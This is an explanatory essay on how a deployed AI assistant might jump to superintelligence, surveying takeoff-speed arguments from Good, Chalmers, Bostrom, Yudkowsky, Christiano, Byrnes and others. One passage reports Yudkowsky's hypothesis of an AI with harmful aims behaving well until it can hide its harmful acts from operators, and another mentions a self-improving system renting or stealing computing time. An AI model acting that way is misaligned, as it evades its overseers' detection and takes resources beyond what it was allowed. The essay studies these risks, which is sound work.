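# Upgrading a deployed AI system to superintelligence: how fast capability could jump and why that is considered a risk

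## What the upgrade scenario is, and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists. The upgrade scenario is one account of how the first might arise. In it, a general-purpose AI system that people already use every day is upgraded, or begins to improve itself, and soon becomes superintelligent. Researchers disagree about whether this could happen in a single step, over a short period of very fast progress, or only gradually. Those who worry about it point out that people would already trust the system and have given it access to their affairs when its abilities changed, and that there might be little time to check whether it still behaved safely.

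Suppose an AI assistant has forty million users. It reads and sends their mail, writes and runs code on their employers' servers, and pays invoices up to a limit each user sets. It has done this for a year without a serious incident. Before launch, the developer tested it for dangerous abilities and found nothing that would justify holding it back. The developer then replaces the model behind the assistant with a far more capable one, but keeps the same name, app and price.

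A developer can improve every running copy of an assistant at once by copying one new model onto all the machines that run it, whereas a firm that wants better accountants has to train them one by one or hire new ones. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, lists such lossless copying among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence. It covers a system's memory as well as its code, so a copy can start work with everything the original had learned. A cautious developer might spread the release over some weeks, but every user would still get the same model.

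Most of what surrounds the model stays the same after the upgrade. Users set the payment limit and granted permission to run code with a weaker system in mind, and their trust is based on a year's experience with that system. The old safety results also come from the predecessor, so they apply to the new model only as far as the two are alike. An update that made the assistant slightly better would inherit the same permissions and trust. Hardly anyone would mind in that case, but the concern grows with the size of the capability jump.

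### Ways to upgrade a system

An upgrade here means any change that makes an existing system more capable. The most familiar kind replaces the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. New weights usually come from a larger training run. Compute (computing hardware and its use) for the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to Genewein and colleagues. Algorithmic efficiency has also improved roughly threefold a year, perhaps more, so developers need less and less compute to reach a given level of performance.

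Developers can also train the existing weights further, either on carefully chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Genewein and colleagues write that, over the past year, these later stages have started to use as much compute as the original training, and even more.

Other upgrades don't change the model's weights. A developer can let the model use more compute on each answer, by reasoning at greater length or by making many attempts and keeping the best. The developer can also improve the software around the model, such as a search engine, a store of notes from earlier work, a program that runs the code the model writes, or a system for dividing a job among several copies of the model. Tools differ from the other upgrades because a new tool can give the assistant with forty million users both more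 ability and more access. For example, connecting the assistant to a company's payroll system lets it do more tasks but also increases the damage it can do.

A new learning method would change more than any of these. Today's models mostly stop learning when training ends, and their weights stay fixed while people use them. Many researchers are working on continual learning, which would let a system gain skill from its work, as a person does in a job. If copies of the system then pooled what they learned, all forty million users would in effect be training one assistant, and there would be no release date at which anyone could stop and test it. Genewein and colleagues classify continual learning as an evolution of current methods. They reserve "paradigm shift" for bigger changes, such as a completely new architecture, which they consider nearly impossible to predict.

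Last, the system may design the improvement itself. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help create better AI systems, which then help create still better ones. An AI system can produce better designs for its successor or better data for the successor to learn from, so a program need not rewrite its own code. Genewein and colleagues count a growing division of labour among many AI agents as a further route. Their example of improvement through data is the game-playing program AlphaZero, whose basic design never changed. It used search to find better moves than it would have picked unaided, trained on the results, and repeated this until it played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level.

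Part of this loop already runs across AI research as a whole. AI systems write research code, help plan and analyse experiments, and assist in chip design. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who in October 2025 described the current stage as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". AI's share of the research has kept growing, but how much this speeds up the research has to be measured separately. No system has yet improved itself from human level to superintelligence, and nobody has observed even a small version of the full jump in a general-purpose system.

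### Good's argument and its hidden premise

The idea that such a loop could run away goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind, which would make the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

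People often quote that line without Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Good opens the paper by saying that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean the paper as a warning against building one.

The philosopher David Chalmers later set out the argument step by step in *The Singularity* (2010). He starts with the first machine that is cleverer than both its designer, who may be human, and every human. He calls the difference in intelligence between designer and machine δ. He then assumes that each machine in the series can build another that exceeds it by at least δ, and does so. It follows by mathematical induction that the series continues and, after enough generations, reaches superintelligence, which Chalmers defines as being as far above the cleverest human as the cleverest human is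 above a mouse. He allows that disasters, a loss of interest or deliberate prevention could interrupt the series.

The weak point in Good's argument is the assumption that every machine in the series can design a better one. Good gave a reason to think that a machine better than humans at design could build something humans could not, but no reason to think that its improvement would be as large as the one before. Chalmers calls the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This means that the next improvement must be no harder for each machine, relative to its greater ability, than the last one was for its maker.

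If each machine designs a better one, as Good described, the result is an explosion only if the gains don't shrink too quickly from one generation to the next. If every generation is 10% more capable than the one before, the fiftieth is more than a hundred times as capable as the original designer. Chalmers offers a different example on behalf of the sceptics, in which a gain of 10% leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this series is still better than its maker, but capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

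The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because cleverer systems are not better designers. Chalmers replies that it only has to hold for one kind of machine that people can build, and only for enough steps to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred. This is a fair reply to the objection that nothing grows without limit. But it leaves open whether returns start to shrink at step three or step three hundred, which seems to be a question more for measurement than for philosophy.

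The phrase "10% more intelligent" has no agreed meaning. Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He suggests replacing intelligence with a more specific ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, since a better programmer may be better at writing programs that program. An explosion in that ability then matters to the extent that other abilities, such as reasoning or scientific work, rise with it. This version requires weaker assumptions than Good's and fits present AI systems fairly well, because so much of their contribution to AI research is code.

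### When it starts, how long it takes, and what comes in between

Good's argument contains no dates, though he did separately predict an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and was wrong. Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularised the word "singularity" for such an event, expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades. These predictions are about when the process would start, so a wrong one is not evidence about what would follow once a machine capable of starting it existed.

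The transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence is usually called takeoff, and it is described as fast or slow depending on how long it takes. Its length is a separate question from when it starts, since a takeoff could begin next year and last for decades, or begin in 2070 and be over in a week. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) simulates a rapid scenario in which strong feedback from AI to AI research brings human-level AI forward by about 19.5 years and superintelligence forward by about 91 years. This shortens the interval between them from 72 years to less than six months. The model is illustrative and its thresholds for "human-level" and "superintelligent" are assumed values, so the figures are not a forecast, but they show how someone could be right about when human-level AI arrives and still be badly wrong about superintelligence.

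The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard categories in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an instalment of an online reading group on the book, he distinguished three kinds of takeoff by the clock:

- slow: decades or centuries
- moderate: months or years
- fast: minutes to days

Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one because the effort put into improving the system would rise, while the difficulty of improving it might well fall. The reading group's organiser set out his reasoning as a chain of ten statements and did not find it convincing. The categories are still used because the speed of a takeoff affects how people could respond. A legislature could act during a takeoff that lasted decades, but in one that lasted days, the only people likely to act are those already on duty at the company.

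Any such duration depends on the chosen start and end points. Genewein and colleagues measure from a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks to one that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The same takeoff would be shorter if measured only until a machine beats the best individual human. Some writers also measure takeoff by the economy, and call it slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A takeoff that is slow by that test could still get from human level to superintelligence in a year, which Bostrom would call moderate.

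A discontinuous jump is a gain far above the previous trend, with no intermediate systems. One way to measure its size is to count the years the same gain would have taken at the old rate of progress. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, treats speed and continuity as separate factors in its textbook. Suppose the assistant's developer releases twenty updates in a year, each a modest improvement on the last, and the twentieth is superintelligent. That takeoff is fast by ordinary standards, but it is continuous, so users and regulators have nineteen weaker systems to learn from, if they can learn that quickly. Suppose instead that a new learning method lifts the assistant overnight from well below human level to slightly above it, and progress is then very slow for thirty years. The overnight jump is discontinuous, but the takeoff as a whole is slow.

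What counts as an intermediate system can also depend on who is looking. A developer might build all twenty versions but release only the last. Its own researchers would see capability rise steadily, while the forty million users, and any government that knew only the released products, would see a sudden jump.

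## The case that a single upgrade could bring a sudden jump

Some researchers expect a jump in capability that would surprise the developer itself, not only outsiders from whom it had withheld its best versions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended this view in a long 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson and gave his fullest account of it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). In that paper's scenario, a project improves its AI system by ordinary means until one change sets off a string of self-improvements that does not level off. The change might be a basic breakthrough or a decision to run an existing design on far more hardware than anyone had tried. Yudkowsky left open whether the climb from there to superintelligence would take years or seconds. Hanson thought many projects would share the improvements, so no single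 one could get far ahead.

Bostrom made a related case in *Superintelligence*, and Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, made a new one in 2025. The three disagree about what would cause the jump, but all think a small change to a system could make it far more capable.

This doesn't mean the next upgrade to the assistant with forty million users is likely to cause a sudden jump. Yudkowsky put the chance that any given advance would start an intelligence explosion at much less than 50%, since no earlier advance had done so, but thought it much more likely that one of them would over the coming decades. For example, if each upgrade had an independent 1% chance of starting an explosion, the chance that at least one of a hundred upgrades would do so is about 63%.

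### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's case starts from a simple relation, which *Superintelligence 6* gives as follows:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort people or machines put into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. If a laboratory doubles its effort and recalcitrance stays the same, intelligence rises twice as fast. If recalcitrance also halves, intelligence rises four times as fast.

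The relation separates two possible reasons for a fast takeoff, but it is true by definition, so it can't show that a takeoff will be fast. Bostrom expects effort to rise once AI reaches human level, at first because success attracts money and researchers, and later because the system does more of the work itself. The crossover is his term for the point at which the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. After that, effort grows with intelligence, and the pace of improvement depends on how recalcitrance changes. Suppose effort is proportional to intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a constant rate. Each doubling takes less time than the one before only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises.

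The crossover may be well beyond the first useful feedback. The reading group's organiser gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's own staff benefit, but if they spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save only 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. More effort also doesn't reliably bring more progress. The organiser compared government funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980, with several measures of how the technology improved, and the two seemed surprisingly little related. This was a quick look at one field, but it is a reason not to assume that extra investment speeds progress.

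Increasing effort takes time, because a laboratory has to raise money, hire people and install machines. For a single upgrade to bring a sudden jump, recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system) has to be so low at that moment that an ordinary amount of work produces an enormous gain, or the upgrade has to start a feedback loop that runs very fast by itself.

Yudkowsky illustrates the feedback loop with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later. The output grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the immediate neutrons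 alone had given the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

For an AI system, k would stand for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. A system with a k slightly below 1 makes a few changes to itself and stalls, so its developers see nothing remarkable. The next version may be only slightly better, yet keep improving. Yudkowsky calls this "bottleneck or breakthrough" and expects few systems to fall between the two and improve themselves slowly and steadily. He uses the uranium reactor to illustrate how a tiny change in a feedback loop can make a very large difference to the result, not as evidence about AI.

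How fast the loop runs also depends on how soon the system can reinvest its gains. An investment that returns 1.001-fold every hour, reinvested each time, grows about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold after a year. Yudkowsky therefore expects a self-improving system to rewrite its own software, or to rent or steal computing time, long before it waits for anyone to build a chip factory.

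### The last missing component

Bostrom's own examples are mostly about low recalcitrance. In one, researchers have everything a human-level system needs except a single key insight. If such a system needs twenty components and developers have nineteen, they may improve the nineteen for years and see only modest gains, because the system can't make full use of them without the twentieth. When somebody finds it, all the earlier improvements take effect at once.

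The assistant with forty million users shows why a single upgrade could carry a system well past human level. It already has wider knowledge than any person, reads a long contract in seconds and can run as thousands of copies. If it lacked only the ability to learn from months of experience in a job, an upgrade that supplied this ability would produce a worker that learns as well as a person and has all of those other advantages from the first day.

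*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, considers a similar argument, using self-driving cars as an example. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at the human level.) By the time these cars can do everything a human driver can, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so cyclists might suddenly become much safer when the cars spread. AI Impacts answers that people usually start using a machine's strengths before the machine can replace them. Drivers used computers to find routes long before a computer could drive. Companies likewise already use the assistant's speed and knowledge, with people supplying the judgement it lacks. The last component would then add less than it seems to, because part of the benefit has already arrived.

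A participant in the reading group's discussion in *Superintelligence 6* makes a more general objection. Any project, such as one to build a better battery, might lack only one insight after everything else is in place, but large projects seldom turn out that way. So the argument needs some reason to think that AI is an exception.

Bostrom also describes a jump that doesn't depend on a late discovery. A system can solve problems with either specialised routines or general reasoning, and it always uses whichever works better. Suppose the routines score 60 and gain one point a year, while general reasoning scores 10 and doubles every year. An observer who sees only the final performance records 60, 61, 62, 80 and 160. General reasoning has grown at the same rate throughout, from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80 to 160, but its growth didn't affect the system's performance until it overtook the routines.

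People could also miss such growth because they tend to regard all systems below human level as equally stupid. Yudkowsky points out that the everyday scale of intelligence runs from the village idiot to Einstein, but a scale that started with bacteria and went up through spiders, lizards and mice would place those two people almost side by side. An AI system could therefore advance through most of the longer scale without impressing anyone.

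According to a comment in the reading group, both points explain how observers might mistake an easy problem for a hard one. They don't explain why general reasoning should improve quickly. They also depend on how closely developers examine the system. A developer that switched off the specialised routines and tested general reasoning alone would see the doubling from the start.

### Unused hardware and unread text

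An overhang is a stock of unused resources that a new method could exploit at once. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) describes how one could build up in computing. If the software for general intelligence proves extremely hard to write while hardware keeps getting cheaper, then by the time somebody writes it, there would be enough cheap machines to run a vast number of copies. These might soon outnumber people and think thousands or millions of times faster.

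To illustrate hardware overhang, suppose a firm owns a million chips, each running one AI worker that does as much as one skilled person. An upgrade then cuts the computing each worker needs to a tenth. As soon as the firm installs it, the same chips can run ten million workers. Without the upgrade, the firm would have needed nine million more chips, plus buildings and electricity for them, to add that many workers.

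This is a large gain for one day, but its size depends on what the firm had before. At the recent pace of about threefold a year, a tenfold improvement in algorithmic efficiency is roughly two years of progress. The upgrade also gives the firm more workers without making any of them smarter, and ten million competent engineers are not obviously a superintelligence. The firm can't repeat the gain without another improvement, because its chips are again fully used. The upgrade would come much closer to a true jump if the chips could run no human-level workers beforehand, since the firm would then go from none to ten million.

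A sudden jump could follow from the way developers build AI systems. Training a system takes far more compute than running a single copy of it, so a firm with enough machines to train the first human-level system could use them to run a great many copies. AI Impacts finds this argument confused. Software firms can always copy a finished program easily, but a new audio player causes no upheaval when it spreads to millions of computers, because it replaces one that was nearly as good. The firm's machines were also running something before the upgrade. If that was a slightly weaker system, copying the new one everywhere brings only a slight improvement, so copying can multiply a jump that has some other cause but can't create one.

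A further objection, from the comments on *Superintelligence 6*, is that if extra hardware is cheap and makes a system much better, a project would surely have bought plenty before its system reached human level. This seems right about AI so far, since the rapid growth in training compute doesn't suggest that developers are putting off cheap improvements. An overhang on the scale that *Why We Need Friendly AI* describes would need a new method that uses hardware much better than present methods.

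Content overhang works the same way, with text in place of chips. People have written down a huge amount of what they know. A system that could not understand this text would gain nothing from it, but as soon as it learned to read well, it could read the whole internet and become far more capable. This was reasonable to imagine when Bostrom wrote his book in 2014. The objection in the reading group was that a machine would probably learn to read by reading, and would have read most of the internet while it was still rather stupid. That is more or less what happened. Developers have trained today's language models on a large part of all public text, and the models became useful gradually as they did so.

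Somebody could reply that understanding has a threshold, and that a system just below it gets almost nothing from a physics textbook that a system just above it could master. Another participant observed that the overhang then no longer explains the jump, and the sudden improvement in understanding itself needs an explanation. Some text may also remain unread. An assistant with access to forty million people's mail and working files can see a great deal that was never on the public internet, but if its weights stay fixed, it learns nothing lasting from any of it. An upgrade that let it learn from those files would give it a smaller overhang of this kind to draw on, though ordinary office work contains fewer new ideas than a library.

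### Humans and chimpanzees

Either a missing component or an overhang would make a jump possible if the right discovery existed. Yudkowsky and Bostrom think evolution has shown that such discoveries exist. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a later instalment of the same reading group, Bostrom attributes humans' dominance to a slightly larger set of mental abilities than other animals have. Humans and chimpanzees have a recent common ancestor and very similar brains, but only humans have built power stations and gone to the Moon.

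Yudkowsky argues that fairly small changes to an existing brain design were enough to turn an animal that could use simple tools into one that could do nuclear physics. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's but otherwise similar, apart from a bigger prefrontal cortex and probably many small adjustments. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species, too few for evolution to have built a complicated new organ.

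Yudkowsky also uses the brain's energy consumption to argue that intelligence did not become steadily harder to improve. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with less energy, and more thinking would bring little benefit, natural selection should favour a smaller brain and leave the saved energy for other uses, such as the immune system. But brains grew during human evolution, so extra thinking must have remained worth the increasing energy it required. This is evidence against any theory in which each further gain in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware. He admits that we can infer very little from it about how large the gains were.

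Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the comparison between chimpanzees and humans is misleading. His reasons appear in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a dialogue about takeoff speeds that quotes at length from an earlier essay of his. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for usefulness at engineering or science, and an ability that isn't selected for can change abruptly as a side effect of something else. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system as useful as possible, so if a general ability is very valuable, they will work to include it early, even in a crude form. An AI with the abilities of a chimpanzee would therefore already have been tuned to do paid work. AI Impacts adds that it is unclear whether humans were so far ahead of their ancestors in what evolution selects for, which is the ability to prosper physically and socially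 in the short term.

Some of the difference between humans and chimpanzees may lie outside individual brains. People talk and write, so each generation starts from what earlier ones found out, and there are many more people than chimpanzees. If language was the decisive step, it may have been a gain that a species can make only once, and today's AI systems already have language. Yudkowsky takes this seriously but replies that chimpanzees who could pass skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra. Humans may also be only just past the threshold, since a person can't hand over a complete skill to someone else, whereas AI systems could copy one exactly.

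The computer scientist Ernest Davis raises a different objection to the comparison in his review of Bostrom's book, which *Superintelligence 8* quotes. He criticises the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. The Moon landing took hundreds of thousands of people and a large industrial economy, and a single very clever person in the Stone Age would not have got far towards it.

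In the 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky accepts that developers select for different things than evolution did, but he thinks the lesson from evolution still applies. He argues that evolution found a small change that made a brain good at a huge range of tasks it had never faced. That change was there to find, whatever the reason evolution found it, and AI research could find something similar. This is a fair argument that such a discovery is possible, but it doesn't show how suddenly researchers would make it. Intermediate species such as *Homo erectus* existed for well over a million years, and nobody knows whether that corresponds to a month of AI research or to thirty years.

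### Byrnes's case for a new learning method

Most people who expect superintelligence soon expect it to come from large language models, the kind of system behind today's assistants. Byrnes expects that these models will never reach it, whatever developers add to them, and that it will come from a different learning method that needs much less compute. His evidence is also the brain, but he focuses more on how it learns than on how it differs from a chimpanzee's. People invented farming, science and rockets with one brain design. The instructions for building it fit into about 25,000 genes, which also encode the rest of the body, so he concludes that the learning method behind human intelligence must be fairly simple. He thinks most of it is in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which repeats much the same small circuit about a hundred million times. Scientists don't know how the circuit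 works, so Byrnes thinks at least one very powerful learning method is still undiscovered.

Byrnes guesses that a human-level system of this kind could run at human speed on roughly one gaming graphics card, and could even be trained there, with about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest language models of 2022. This is an extraordinary claim, and it depends on his opinions about which of the brain's activities matter for thinking. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections between nerve cells. Storing a single byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card, so his guess can only be right if most of that detail is unnecessary.

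If he is right, training from scratch to the level of an adult human might take a couple of weeks on a few ordinary data-centre chips. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford it, and existing chips could run hundreds of millions of copies. This would be an extreme form of the hardware overhang. The objection that developers would already have used the hardware would not apply, because they have been using it for a method that needs far more of it.

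Byrnes also argues that such a system would not pause at human level for a few years. He says language models get most of their ability from imitating what people have written, which makes them useful early but helps much less beyond the limits of human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess and Go. For most of its development, language models would be better at everything it could do, and few people would take much interest in it. By the time it could do valuable intellectual work of its own, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. They could then improve it further by making it larger, running it faster or letting copies share what they had learned.

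Byrnes estimates that the remaining research would take between zero and 30 person-years. The scenario *AI 2027*, which starts from language models, allows millions of person-years for the same stretch. Byrnes expects it to take between almost no time and two years, since a single training run might pass both thresholds within a week. In his view, the language-model route is fast only if effort grows even faster than recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for how hard a system is to improve. On his own route, recalcitrance stays low throughout, so the takeoff would be sharp even if the system never improved itself.

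Byrnes's scenario doesn't fit the upgrade of a deployed system well. He doubts that anyone would release the new kind of AI before it became superintelligent, because its developers would still be testing it. A company could build the method into an assistant that people already use, but in his view the dangerous jump would probably have happened in the laboratory first.

His low opinion of language models also looks less justified than it did in 2025. He expected them to remain research aids like search engines, but they have since taken over a growing share of AI research. A better method may still exist, but language models are now more likely to help find it, and the more capable they are when it is found, the smaller the step up to whatever replaces them.

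### Does a worse version come first?

Christiano's main objection to all of these mechanisms is that before anyone builds a very powerful AI system, somebody will normally have built a slightly worse one and put it to work. In his dialogue with Yudkowsky, he says that if a prototype could turn itself into a superintelligence in a day, a system from years earlier could have done it in a month, and that earlier system would have become superintelligent first. He expects capability to rise fast but continuously.

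He bases this on how people invest. Anyone who could raise the money for a system capable of taking over the world could, six months earlier, have raised half as much for one that would only transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. He grants that individual projects often improve suddenly, as when a team learns of a technique it had overlooked, but says the leading projects have already used the easy techniques. In his account, a sudden advance like that of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, happens when a large laboratory enters a field where single programmers had been setting the records. No such opening should remain in a field where companies have invested trillions of dollars.

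AI Impacts reached a similar conclusion after reviewing eleven arguments for a jump around the arrival of human-level AI. It first looked at how often technologies jump and found that single advances worth more than ten years of earlier progress were rare. At the time, it had confirmed about five. It then asked whether any of the eleven arguments showed that AI was unusual, and found none of them convincing. One argument was that intelligence might be one simple idea, but people have invented many simple things and jumps are still rare. The group called the question open and said what would change its mind, such as evidence that simple inventions do tend to cause jumps.

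AI Impacts also replies to the argument that a small improvement can suddenly matter a great deal if it crosses a threshold, as when a boat becomes just good enough to reach the next island. It imagines a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful when its bullets pass 500 metres a second. Manufacturers who know this will spend up to almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so bullet speed jumps but the value a buyer gets for each dollar does not. Nuclear weapons may be a real example, since explosive power per kilogram jumped in 1945 but explosive power per dollar did not clearly do so. The group presents this as a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well history supports it. The argument is also less reassuring about safety than about economics, because an AI system that could suddenly break into any bank would be just as dangerous if it had been very expensive to develop.

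Yudkowsky agrees that worse versions will come first, just as the Chicago reactor was almost critical an hour before it went critical. But he denies that a system with 95% of the technology must have close to 95% of the effect, or even 10%. AlphaGo added little to earlier AI research, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go. He knows of no digital currency that appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of the same ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His clearest case is self-improvement, where k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. Systems with a k of 0.999 and 1.001 are almost identical in their engineering, but self-improvement sustains itself only in the second.

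He adds two reasons why the effects of an earlier system might stay hidden. Regulation can keep a product off the market for years after it works, so a laboratory could own a very powerful prototype while the economy showed no sign of it. An AI system with harmful aims might also hold back to avoid being caught. If its operators would notice one in twenty of its harmful acts, it does best to behave well. A slight improvement in its ability to hide those acts, so that its operators would notice none, could then change its behaviour completely.

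Christiano answers that if AI technology can go straight from useless to overwhelming, there should be smaller examples, such as products that go straight from no income to billions of dollars a year. He and Yudkowsky tried to turn this into a bet on Codex, a coding assistant that OpenAI had released that summer. Christiano expected its income to grow smoothly. Yudkowsky said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years would surprise him much, and they had trouble finding terms that would test both views.

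Yudkowsky's examples show that a forerunner can have most of the parts of a later invention but little of its effect. They don't show that this is common, and the short list of past jumps supports Christiano on that point. Yudkowsky disputes how much the list proves, because he thinks past technologies, which couldn't redesign themselves, are a poor guide to a machine that can.

Christiano does accept one route to a very sudden takeoff. If people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the systems could do, and then one day changed their minds, he thinks a hard takeoff would be very likely. Their restraint would have created its own overhang. For example, if a company barred its assistant from its research laboratories for several years while the assistant kept getting better at everything else, a single change of permissions could use up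 the whole overhang.

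## The case for a fast but continuous rise through automated AI research

Christiano expects AI systems to improve in many ordinary steps rather than one sudden jump, but he doesn't expect a calm transition. Each step would make AI research somewhat faster, so the next would come sooner. Progress would be smooth but ever steeper, and the climb from human level to superintelligence might take only a few years. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but skiing down would still be dangerous.

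Alexander was reviewing a model by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought. In that model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

### Christiano's forecast

Christiano set out his view in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, which proposed calling a takeoff slow if a four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling. AI Impacts quotes the test as also requiring an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

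"Slow" is a misleading word for this kind of takeoff, because even one that only just qualified would include faster economic growth than the world has ever had. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, while the world economy grows by about 3% and takes more than twenty years to double. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took a thousand years, the next about 600, and later ones 200, 100 and 40. The shortest took 15 years and ended in 1975.

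Christiano writes that this history strongly influences his view of the future, because it shows growth speeding up over many centuries. The last fifty years don't fit the pattern well, because doublings have again taken twenty years or more. The history shows that growth can accelerate for a very long time without a sudden break, but we can't tell from it whether AI will make growth accelerate again.

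In his dialogue with Yudkowsky, Christiano proposes to estimate the speed of takeoff from how quickly AI is improving when its contribution to research first matches that of people. Suppose human researchers produce 100 units of progress a year, while AI systems start at one unit and double their contribution every year. Total progress rises by only 1% in the first year, from 101 to 102. The AI systems overtake the people in the seventh year, when the total rises by 39%, from 164 to 228. Someone who watched only the total would see a sharp bend at that point, even though the AI contribution had doubled every year. For a takeoff to last seconds, AI would have to double its contribution within seconds while still contributing less than people. Christiano sees no reason to expect that, and guessed that the doubling time at the crossover would be about a year.

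Christiano does expect the pace to increase afterwards. In a discussion with Yudkowsky, he said that once AI had made the whole field of AI research twice as fast, it might take only another six months to double the field's speed again, and three months for the next doubling. Yudkowsky asked whether the whole field included the journal editors who approve the papers. Christiano replied that he meant the field's total output, including the effect of any bottlenecks. He said that if a human gatekeeper came to limit that output, his forecast would have been wrong.

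Yudkowsky also objected to the economic test. He thought regulation would keep powerful prototypes off the market, so his main forecast was that world output would keep growing at about 5% a year until a superintelligence killed everyone. His objection to the test could be right even if he is wrong about that outcome. An AI company can use a new system in its own research on the day the system finishes training, so AI research could speed up tenfold while world output barely changed. More recent versions of the argument are mostly about what happens inside the company.

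### A workforce that improves itself

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that AI systems able to do all AI research could start a runaway feedback loop without any additional computer chips. The systems would do this by improving software, meaning the algorithms, the training data and the methods for training and running models. A chip factory takes years to build, but a laboratory can use a better algorithm almost as soon as it has tested it.

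In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how the loop works. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they add to the research workforce. The larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which add to the workforce again. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Davidson, Eth and senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic.

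Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if it had AI systems that were good enough and cost no more to run than today's. The leading companies now employ thousands. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

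To reach these numbers, a company would have to take all its computing power away from its customers, including the forty million people who use the assistant. An AI system as good as a top researcher might also need to reason for much longer than the models in that test. But the gap between thousands and millions is so wide that AI would do most of the research even if the estimate were a hundred times too high.

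To judge whether so many extra researchers would make much difference, Chan and colleagues suggest considering the reverse. AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers, or with researchers working at a tenth of the speed. This is good evidence that research labour matters now, but it doesn't settle how much extra labour would help. Additional researchers could run short of computers for their experiments, just as a restaurant with ten times as many cooks would soon run out of stoves.

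Feedback loops of this kind are common in technology. Better chips, for example, run better programs for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think AI research may differ because AI systems could take over so much of the work. A faster chip speeds up only part of chip design, and engineers do the rest at their usual pace. In fully automated research, every gain in software would speed up the whole process. Even at the current pace of efficiency improvements, they write, the automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

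The best-known scenario of such a loop is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and Alexander. It begins with a superhuman coder, which its *Timelines Forecast* defines as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. By mid-2027, Agent-2 and Agent-3 do most of the research at a fictional company, OpenBrain, and progress there is ten times as fast as it would be without them. They help create Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, and OpenBrain has a superintelligence by the end of the year.

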